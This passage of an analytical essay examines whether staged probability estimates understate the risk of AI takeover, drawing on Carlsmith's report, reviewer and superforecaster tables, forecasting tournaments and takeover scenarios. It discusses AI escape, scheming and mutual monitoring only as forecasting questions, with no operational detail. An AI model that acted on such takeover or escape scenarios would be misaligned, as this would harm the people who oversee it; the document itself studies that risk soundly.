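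Collier also cares about the details because they affect policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She thinks this proposal follows from their particular story, in which the danger is a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. She notes that even *AI 2027* predicts several competing AIs that become more dangerous over years, which would give humans many chances to catch them.

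Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story, partly because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability. That is a good reason to think it more probable. He also cites its believable laboratories and national security institutions, but this reason is more doubtful, because familiar settings can make a story feel realistic without making it more likely.

He still doubts that either story will happen. He thinks that when today's models misbehave, it is usually because they misunderstand a task or pursue it in the wrong way, not because they are secretly working towards a goal of their own. If that continues, developers can use AI systems to monitor each other with little fear that they will conspire. He allows that more capable models might start to scheme, but expects some warning signs first.

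Barak guesses that if advanced AI does turn out badly, the result will be a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single event or cause is to blame. This would not make a gripping story, but such a broad category covers an enormous number of possible futures, while the Sable story describes only one. Carlsmith had a similar worry about the scenario in his report, which was much less detailed than the Sable story but still felt to him like one very specific way for things to go.

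### The case for speculation

People often write such stories to answer sceptics. Critch and Tsimerman say that many people respond to warnings about extinction by asking "But how?", and they wrote their scenarios as answers. They sort every way that AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories, according to who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI system. A case that fits several categories goes into the first that matches.

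The categories cover every possibility, but the stories inside them are very specific. In the story where nobody intends to kill, humanoid robots become common from 2027, gain legal rights and dominate the workforce and politics. Farmland then becomes more valuable as a site for solar panels, and most people starve. In another story, AI companies learn to automate most of their own research in 2025. That did not happen, so the story is wrong as written, but this hardly affects the chance that a conflict between companies and governments will one day end in disaster. Critch and Tsimerman present the stories as possibilities that people can prevent and give them no probabilities.

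A story is a reasonable answer to someone who asks how an AI takeover could happen. If she gives takeover almost no chance because she can't imagine a route to it, she should raise her estimate once she sees a workable one. Her new estimate should depend on how many such routes there are and how likely each one is, which she can't learn from a single story.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument for detailed scenarios in *Dark Speculation*. In most fields, they say, analysts know what can go wrong. If a new drug might damage the liver, for instance, doctors already understand liver damage and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody has yet thought of all the possible disasters, and analysts can't assign a probability to an event they have never considered. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future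 risks only from past experience.

They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the model, an analyst needs some idea of what the catastrophes would be and how much damage each would do. If she can think of only half the kinds, and all kinds contribute equally to the expected loss, her estimate will be half of what it should be.

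Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe stories and that insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would cause. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat. Over time, fewer events would remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues think this would also restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters would have to put limited probabilities on implausible stories. Underwriters can divide a detailed story into stages and estimate how likely each one is, which is hard to do with a vague fear.

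Governments already use scenarios in a similar way. An American terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the districts the cloud would reach. Insurers needed these details because their losses depended on where the cloud went. They then estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The programme did not ask them for the probability of that exact attack, which would have been minuscule.

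Takeover stories can serve the same purpose. A detailed account of how an AI system escapes can help people estimate whether anyone would notice, how quickly they could respond and which safeguards would fail. These are conditional probabilities, and the story helps by specifying the conditions. It helps much less in estimating how likely the escape is.

Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently. This should stop storytellers from setting the odds of their own stories, but it won't fully protect the underwriters, who have to imagine each story in order to judge it. Carroll's students pictured election results they hadn't invented, and that was enough to change their predictions. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend analysing several categories of risk in parallel. That would help underwriters keep the alternatives in mind, but Tetlock's experts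 also considered several futures, and the sum of their probabilities still rose far above 100%. The underwriters would have to check that their probabilities for competing futures were consistent.

After his experiment, Tetlock still saw a use for scenarios. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining stories about plausible futures with an explicit probability for each. A reader of takeover stories can do something similar by writing down her estimate of the probability of takeover before and after reading. If her estimate rises and she can't name a route to takeover or a fact that she hadn't considered before, she has good reason to return to the first estimate.

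## Staged forecasts checked against what happened

Experiments and forecasts with known outcomes can show whether people's estimates are too high or too low, and sometimes whether dividing a question into parts makes them more accurate. Much of the research on stories and scenarios shows only that people's answers are inconsistent.

### Compound bets and split judgements

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on marbles drawn from bags whose contents they knew. Each marble went back into the bag after it was drawn.

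| Bet | True chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven-in-a-row bet to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red marble in seven, which is the reverse of the order of their chances of winning. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the chance of one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjusting it too little for the number of draws. People therefore overestimate the chance that every step in a long chain of likely steps happens, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely routes works. A forecaster could make both mistakes about AI takeover, since any one takeover story is a chain of steps and takeover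 in general can happen by several routes.

The true chances are so close together that we can tell from the bettors' choices which way they erred, but not by how much. The bettors also knew what was in each bag, so multiplying would have given them the right answer. Bar-Hillel's result is a good argument for multiplying when the stage probabilities are known, but they aren't known in a takeover estimate.

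Splitting a judgement doesn't have to mean multiplying a chain. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained through Decomposition*, analysed a version in which the estimator judges an event under each of several background conditions and takes a weighted average:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

Their analysis of random error is mathematical. This kind of splitting can give a more reliable answer than a direct judgement, as long as the separate judgements aren't much noisier than the direct one. Random errors partly cancel in an average but build up in a product. If each figure is typically off by a tenth of its value, an equal average of two similar figures will be off by about 7%, and a product of six by about 24%. Someone unsure whether AI will be easy or hard to make safe might therefore do better to estimate the probability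 of takeover in each case and average the results than to add another stage.

Donald MacGregor's review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), mostly covers estimates of quantities. It recommends splitting an estimate into parts when people are very uncertain about the answer, and estimating directly otherwise. Splitting a quantity works because people know something about the parts. Someone with no idea how much coffee a country drinks may know roughly how many people live there and how much one person drinks. AI takeover is uncertain enough to meet MacGregor's condition, but few people know the chance that a government would shut down a dangerous AI system any better than they know the chance of takeover.

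### What tournament forecasters do

Forecasting tournaments provide a larger record. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA had teams forecast hundreds of mostly geopolitical events. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of the winning team, led by Tetlock and Mellers. Tetlock advises aspiring superforecasters to break seemingly intractable problems into tractable parts. He also advises against swapping a hard question for an easier one. For instance, a forecaster asked whether tests will find polonium in Yasser Arafat's body may instead answer whether Israel would have been willing to assassinate him.

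There is much less evidence that splitting questions made anyone more accurate. The project asked trained forecasters which principles from their training they had used, and they tagged 69% of their explanations with these principles. Only the use of comparison classes, meaning similar past cases, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. An hour of training improved accuracy in all four years, but it covered many techniques, so this result doesn't show whether splitting questions helped. The evidence for counting earlier cases, as Silver did for his revised Trump figure, is therefore clearer than the evidence for dividing an event into stages. There are no earlier AI takeovers to count, but a forecaster may find comparison classes for single stages, such as how often companies release products they know to be unsafe.

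The project also moved its combined forecasts further from 50% before submitting them, which suggests its leaders thought the averages were too cautious. According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters' predictions became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest five percentage points, although he later added that the figure may have been ten. Differences this small matter even more in a long chain of stages. But the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, so the tournament provides little evidence about how well anyone judges near-certain stages.

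### AI forecasters and chains of requirements

At least some AI forecasting systems also reason about lists of requirements. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking a system from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave 7%, citing "a tough conjunctive chain of requirements". Researchers would have to beat more than 200 viruses, get products through trials and approval in time, and persuade people to use them against a mild illness. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

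The three answers are close, but they could share an error, and nobody will know until 2040. FutureSearch's explanation also has familiar weaknesses. FutureSearch calls the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", which sets aside one of the more plausible routes to success. It also counts poor national data on colds as an obstacle, although missing data would only make a fall in infections harder to prove.

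On questions that resolve sooner, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several of these systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for current information on them and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the median of the superforecasters' individual forecasts on questions drawn from prediction platforms, many of which concern one-off events. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, and the Institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

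Cassi's success doesn't show that splitting questions helps, because its system also searches and averages, and no published comparison removes only the sub-questions. Developers could run that test cheaply by having the same model answer thousands of questions with and without sub-questions, then comparing the calibration of the answers. This would be a far larger study of staged forecasting than any done with people.

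### Forecasts of AI progress

The most relevant test of human forecasters began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

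| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

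Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Forecasting a test score doesn't require multiplying probabilities, so the multiple-stage fallacy can't explain this error. When a staged forecast of AI progress turns out too low, the forecaster may simply have expected slower progress.

Multiplying would have made the forecasts much worse, however. Treating the four results as stages and multiplying the superforecasters' figures would have given a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The experts' figures would have given about 1 in 500. All four happened. The results share an obvious cause, the rapid improvement of large AI models, so a forecaster who learned of one should have sharply raised her probabilities for the others. For the same reason, the four misses are closer to a single piece of evidence about forecasters than to four independent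 ones.

Forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. This may be because carbon capture requires sites, funding and large machines, any of which can delay a project, while an AI model can improve quickly once its developers have the computing power. If so, people underestimate progress that depends on software and overestimate progress that depends on building things. Two technologies are too few to establish this, but staged forecasts of AI often include both kinds of progress.

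Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts.

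The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. So the superforecasters' larger errors about AI progress are a reason to doubt their timelines. Those errors are much weaker evidence that their low takeover estimates are wrong, because someone can expect AI to improve quickly and still think people will keep control of it.

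### Ten requirements for transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is a staged forecast explicit enough to check in parts. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer. They forecast transformative AGI rather than takeover, and define it as artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is much more demanding than requiring AI to do most things a person can. They give each requirement a probability, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

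| Requirement by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
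| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

A general habit of cautiously shading estimates towards 50% can't explain the low total. If every estimate had been moved a fifth of the way towards 50%, reversing that and capping the highest figures at 100% would lower the total to about 0.3%, because the 16% for running costs would fall to 7.5%. The total is low mainly because of the first three requirements, and it would be 10% if all three were certain.

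The deadline is sixteen years away, so nobody can yet say that any of the ten requirements has failed, but there is already evidence on several of them. In his replies to comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Sanders wrote that the algorithms for AGI clearly did not exist in 2023, and that forecasts above 60% for the first requirement were completely reasonable. Since then, AI has reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and matched the best human forecasters, whose work requires judgement about unfamiliar events. A forecaster should now put the first requirement well above 60%. But even raising it to 100% would increase the total only to 0.7% if the other nine estimates stayed the same.

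Sanders explained that fast learning becomes a bigger obstacle the later AGI arrives, because an AGI developed in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. His 40% estimate for fast learning therefore averages over early and late arrivals. If the algorithms now look likely to come early, that estimate should rise, and so should the probability that industry has time to build the robots and chips.

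#### Self-driving cars and the speed of learning

Sanders's main evidence on learning was self-driving cars, which he said were learning more slowly than teenagers despite massive investment. A program can learn the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, because a computer can simulate the board perfectly and determine who has won. Driving simulations are less accurate, and real driving data is slow and expensive to collect.

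Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities and, by the company's own analysis, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The cars need far more practice than a teenager does, as Sanders said, but a company can copy what one car learns to every other car, so slow learning did not prevent a working and apparently safe service. His critic in the comments had similarly argued that tens of thousands of copies of an AI system can practise at once. This is a reason to raise the 40%, although driving is only one job and the requirement covers nearly all jobs. Sanders doubted, for example, that an AI could become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children.

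#### The cost of running AI

The 16% probability for running costs depended on improving efficiency by a factor of at least 100,000. The critic thought this was the least convincing part of the paper, because computers already matched people at many visual tasks with far less computing power than the estimate seemed to require. Sanders replied that AI would surpass people at more and more tasks, but the first AGIs would be expensive and uneven.

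The forecast about colds allows a rough check. It cost $8, took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A person spending only two minutes on each source would need about seven hours, so the price was a little over $1 per hour of human work, far below the $25 limit. But AI already does this task well, while the limit applies to AI that can do nearly everything, and the remaining tasks may cost more. Low prices for some expert work still make 16% look too low, but they aren't enough to estimate by how much.

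#### Requirements that could make up for each other

The critic also complained that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer had made their case "very unnecessarily conjunctive". If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average only 1 time in 32. But their sum will be above average half the time, because a large value for one can make up for a small value for another. Similarly, unexpectedly efficient software could make up for a shortage of chips.

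Sanders replied that the probabilities multiplied in the paper were conditional. This answers the charge that the paper ignored how the requirements depend on each other, but transformative AGI might still arrive without one of them being met. The critic later withdrew part of the complaint because the paper's estimate of running costs does account for algorithms more efficient than the brain.

Another critic objected to how the paper estimated the last five requirements. Taken literally, the figure for pandemics is conditional on the algorithms, robots and chip factories already existing. A pandemic in 2030 that prevented the factories from being built can't have happened in that world, so the figure should cover only later pandemics. Yet the paper justifies some of the danger by assuming that AGI exists and someone could use it to create a pandemic. The critic argued that mixing the order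 of events in time with their order in the argument makes the total too low. Sanders answered that AGI would exist for some time before it became transformative, and such a disaster could happen during that period. The dispute has little effect on the total, which would rise only to 1.1% if all five requirements were removed.

No war, pandemic, depression or law has derailed AI development since 2023, but this is weak evidence. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer put the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment at 38%. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, three and a half years without a derailment raise that to about 45%, and the overall estimate from 0.4% to just under 0.5%. Evidence on the robots and chip factories will also come slowly, since both depend on how much industry can build by 2043. Forecasters can expect too much of heavy industry, as they did with carbon capture.

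Sanders denied that his low total was overconfident. He said it came from uncertainty about the parts, and that his critic was more confident than he was because the critic treated AGI algorithms and rapid self-improvement as very likely. But an estimate of 0.4% also means 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043. Evidence since 2023 makes that confidence harder to defend, because three of the requirements that lowered the total most now look more likely to be met. Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, so the dispute is mostly about how soon it will arrive.

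Sanders's critic wrote that a good record on comparable questions would outweigh theoretical objections to the method. Sanders had done well in forecasting competitions with questions on subjects such as solar cells and drone delivery, but he advised against giving this much weight and attributed it to common sense, time and luck.

### Carlsmith's early premises

Carlsmith's first two premises can also be compared with events. The first, which he gave a 65% probability, is that by 2070 people will be able to build affordable systems that combine advanced abilities, planning and an understanding of what they could gain from power. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and AI rivals the best human forecasters, a skill that is valuable in business and politics. How well these systems understand what they could gain from power is harder to judge from outside. With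 more than four decades left, 65% now looks too low.

People argued online in 2025 about Carlsmith's 80% for the second premise. One critic described it as only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, and treated it as a clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Another participant agreed that the report suffered from the fallacy, but pointed out that the critic had misstated the premise, which is that there will be strong incentives to build systems with all three properties once they are feasible. People might try to build such systems without a strong incentive. There might also be an enormous incentive to build AI agents, but with a different design that lacks one of the properties and works better. The critic accepted the correction.

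A third participant thought even the corrected premise was close to certain and offered to bet on it, with annual spending of more than $1 billion as the test. The defender of Carlsmith's wording gave it 90% to 95% and agreed that people would very probably pay more than $50 billion for such a system immediately. The remaining doubt was about which design would be most competitive when the time came. Carlsmith's report gives little indication of what counts as a strong incentive, so two people can agree about the AI industry and still assign different probabilities.

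The choice has a modest effect. Raising the second premise from 80% to 95% takes Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment from 5.4% to 6.4%. If both early premises were certain, the probability would be 10.4%. The rest of the gap between Carlsmith and someone who expects takeover comes from different estimates of how hard it is to make AI safe, whether unsafe systems seek power, and whether people stop them.

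Success with the early premises could still be evidence about the later ones, if the people who expected rapid progress also understand the later questions better. Suppose a pessimist gave each early premise 95%, against Carlsmith's 65% and 80%. If both come true, the odds on the pessimist's general picture rise by a factor of 1.7, so a reader's trust in it should rise from, say, 30% to about 43%. That increase matters, but an optimist who expected powerful AI and expected people to control it would gain just as much. The tournament results also give reason for caution, because better short-term forecasters did not lean towards either high or low estimates of long-term risk.

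The timing of progress affects the later premises more directly. If systems with all three properties arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have less time to learn how to make them safe, which makes the third premise more likely. Early arrival also leaves more years before the deadline for something to go wrong. Carlsmith's figures for the later premises average over early and late arrivals, so anyone who now expects an early arrival should reconsider each figure.

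Examples such as these can't show how often staged forecasts fail, because people tend to pick forecasts that failed. Silver's forecast is famous because Trump won. If a hundred forecasters each multiplied the probabilities of the stages and reached a well-founded 2%, about two of the events would still happen, and critics would remember those two. A fair test would collect both staged estimates and direct estimates of the same events before anyone knew the outcomes, and then score all of them.

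The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. Other questions concern research spending, employment and software's share of the American economy. The results will provide more evidence about how quickly AI advances and spreads, but they won't test whether powerful systems seek control or whether people can stop them.

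## Takeover estimates made in stages and as a whole

Researchers can test whether splitting takeover into stages lowers people's estimates without waiting for the outcome. They can ask each person to estimate the probability of the same event both in stages and as a whole. If the multiple-stage fallacy is common, the staged estimate should usually be lower.

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report came close to doing this. A public table lists the probabilities that twelve of them gave his premises, along with their overall probabilities of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The "product" column below shows the result of multiplying each reviewer's premise probabilities.

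| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
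| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
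| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Eleven reviewers gave enough figures to multiply, and for ten of them the product is within about a percentage point of their overall figure. They almost certainly got the overall figure by multiplying. Thorstad's, for example, is one in five million, which nobody would reach by intuition. The close match therefore doesn't show that staged and whole estimates agree, because most of these reviewers didn't estimate the overall risk separately.

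Kokotajlo is the exception. His stages multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%, and the multiple-stage fallacy was one of his worries about the report. Other routes to catastrophe probably don't explain the whole gap. He gave a 77% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would be possible by 2070, and the product of his stages accounts for 44 of those 77 percentage points. Unless weaker systems could also cause a catastrophe, a total of 65% requires one in nearly two thirds of the remaining 33 points, where at least one of the other premises is false.

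More likely, he thinks his own stage probabilities are too low. He could close the gap by raising the middle four to about 96% each. This is how the multiple-stage fallacy would appear to someone committing it, but he already believed the fallacy was real when he gave his answers, so his case is weak evidence that other people commit it.

### Which stages divide the reviewers

Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on alignment difficulty, 190 on disempowerment, and 14 on the other four stages combined. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity would lose power permanently.

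The other reviewers' disagreements are spread over more stages. Kokotajlo's product is 84 times Aschenbrenner's, although their estimates for any one stage differ by at most a factor of five. The two largest gaps are over disempowerment, where Aschenbrenner gave 20% and Kokotajlo 95%, and over whether the systems will be possible by 2070, where they gave 25% and 77%. Aschenbrenner expected misbehaving systems to be fairly easy to correct in a world with many competing powers, good cybersecurity and help from other AI.

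The first anonymous reviewer gave only a 10% chance that power-seeking would cause a trillion dollars of damage, but a 90% chance that it would disempower humanity if it did. The second estimate is an example of updating on an earlier stage. The reviewer expected early warnings and corrections to prevent serious damage, so if the damage happens anyway, those warnings and corrections must have failed.

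Wallace's low total comes mainly from his 10% for the first premise, which recent AI progress has made hard to defend. Raising it to 100% and keeping his other estimates the same would take his total from 1.7% to 17%. But the other estimates may need to change too. He suspected that people would have to understand an AI system's goals to build it at all, and doubted that they would instil those goals with anything as crude as training data. If such systems arrive early and people do make them with training data, his 30% for alignment difficulty should also rise.

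### Reviewers who are high or low throughout

One analyst of the table calculated the correlation between reviewers' answers for each of the 15 possible pairs of the six stages, and 13 were positive. Reviewers who gave a high probability to one stage tended to give high probabilities to the others.

The signs of the correlations aren't independent, because each stage appears in five of the pairs. If they were independent, and each was as likely to be positive as negative, a result this lopsided would occur only 0.4% of the time. The analyst warned readers not to trust that figure. The analyst also had to divide Soares's combined answers between separate stages. When Soares's answers and Thorstad's extreme figures are left out, 11 of the 15 correlations are still positive, though some are very weak.

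A correlation between reviewers' answers for different stages doesn't show that they failed to condition on the earlier ones. If one reviewer gives every stage 90% and another gives every stage 20%, both assuming that the earlier stages have happened, their answers are perfectly correlated because they have different general views of AI, and neither has made an error. Detecting a failure to update would require knowing how a reviewer's answer for a later stage changes when she assumes the earlier ones, and the table gives only her final figures.

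The correlations do matter to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to trust. Nine reviewers gave a figure for all six stages. If she averages their answers for each stage and multiplies the averages, she gets 5.6%. If she multiplies each reviewer's own stages and then averages the nine products, she gets 11.2%. The second method is right if she thinks each reviewer is equally likely to have the correct picture. The first combines one reviewer's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment, so high answers occur together less often than they do among the reviewers. She could therefore halve her estimate by failing to update on the earlier stages, even though none of the reviewers made that mistake.

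### The superforecasters' two figures

A larger group reviewed the report later. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for this review with the forecasting company Good Judgment. Twenty-one superforecasters first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where 12 more joined them. The group gave its final answers in May 2023. The table shows the median answers.

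| Question | Carlsmith | Superforecasters working alone | Superforecasters in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

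In the first round, the product of the medians was three times the median overall answer. The product then fell while the overall answer rose, and in the final round the overall answer was about five times the product. Only the final-round gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy.

Medians can behave like this even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three forecasters judge an outcome with two stages:

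| Forecaster | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Clara | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| David | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

All three multiplied correctly, but the product of the two stage medians is 1%, while the median of the three totals is 9%. If David instead gives each stage 90%, the product of the medians rises to 81% and the median total stays at 9%. The product of the medians can therefore be lower or higher than the median total, depending on how people combine high and low answers across the stages.

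Likewise, for the nine reviewers with complete answers, multiplying their median answers gives 9.6%, but the median of their individual products is 3.5%. The superforecasters' 1% and 0.2% are therefore not evidence of bias in either direction. Some superforecasters also skipped questions, so the first-round medians don't all describe the same people.

Individual answers would be more informative. One superforecaster's stage probabilities multiply to 0.29%, and their overall answer was 0.3%, so they probably just multiplied the stages. Another gave probabilities for four stages that alone multiply to 0.0003%, but put the overall probability at "20% or around 0%". This forecaster may have read the question in two ways.

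The survey also asked the superforecasters directly about the fallacy. They had to say whether multiplying the stage probabilities gave a significantly different answer from a direct estimate, and in which direction. The question sensibly covered only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, so other routes to catastrophe could not explain a difference. But it came at the end of the survey, after the forecasters had given their stage probabilities, and anyone who had multiplied them would have found it hard to forget the result. Carlsmith published the question with the results but did not include a tally of the replies.

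### Why the superforecasters' total is low

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their final medians imply a 42% chance that all three hold, twice his 21%. Their overall estimate is lower than his because they gave much lower probabilities to serious damage and, above all, to disempowerment.

A general reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't account for this. Someone who moved every figure a fifth of the way towards 50% would never give an answer below 10%, but the forecasters' median for disempowerment was 5%. A failure to update is harder to rule out. The 5% is meant for a world where people have deployed dangerous systems despite the warnings and those systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who pictured today's governments and companies instead might choose too low a figure. But a low figure could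 also reflect a belief that damage on that scale would finally provoke an effective response.

Superforecasters also gave low estimates when the question wasn't divided into stages. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they were asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Their median probability was 0.73% for such a catastrophe by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100, while the experts' medians were 5% and 12%. Such a catastrophe isn't the same event as takeover, but if stages were the main reason for the superforecasters' low takeover estimates, these figures would probably have been much higher.

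The Good Judgment group also answered two questions that did not rely on Carlsmith's premises. Their median estimates were a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, though the earlier caution about combining medians also applies here.

That figure can't be compared directly with either of the others because it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. It would match the overall answer of 1% if 42% of the risk fell before 2070, and the product of 0.2% if only 9% did. The definitions also differ. The forecasters thought the systems in Carlsmith's first premise were twice as likely as AGI to exist by 2070, so they evidently considered AGI harder to achieve, and a system short of AGI might still cause a catastrophe.

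An estimate of takeover alone must also leave out the final premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters gave that premise only a 40% chance. Multiplying their medians for the first five premises gives a 0.5% chance of disempowerment. If their overall answer of 1% assumes the same 40% chance, it corresponds to a takeover probability of about 2.5%. Both figures are below Carlsmith's 5.4%, but the disagreement is smaller than the estimates that include the final premise, 0.2% and 5%, suggest.

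After the project, Carlsmith became only slightly less confident in his own view. The forecasters' written arguments mostly did not persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions so far in the future. He was particularly unwilling to defer to them on the final premise, which he regards as largely a matter of ethics.

### Carlsmith's shorter and reversed versions

Carlsmith had already tried to test how the structure of his estimate affected the result. In an appendix, he reduces the argument to three premises. He gives 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building a dangerous system that looks attractive, and 20% to such systems then disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the long version because here he doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems.

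The three figures multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six. If splitting the argument had lowered his estimate, merging the stages should have raised it. The three-premise total should also be at least as high as the six-premise total, because any future that satisfies all six premises satisfies these three. For that, the last figure would have to be at least 22.6% instead of 20%. Carlsmith rounds both totals to 5% and considers differences this small to be noise.

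Carlsmith also rewrote the argument in terms of what would keep humanity safe. The long version of this list gives a 35% chance that the systems will not be possible, a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentives if they are, and so on, for a total of about 95% in favour of safety. Each figure is 100% minus the corresponding one in the original, so the two versions had to agree. Somebody who had never seen the original might answer differently. If she gave humanity a 70% chance of stopping the damage from growing into disempowerment, instead of Carlsmith's 60%, the risk would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%.

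Carlsmith adjusted the numbers in his versions to make them consistent, so their agreement can't show that his estimate is free of bias. An estimator who has settled on 5% can find stage probabilities that produce it for any number of stages. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to prevent bias, because he was so used to thinking in six premises, but he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful. The comparison would be a real test only if different people judged each version without knowing the others' conclusions.

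### Uncertainty about the stages

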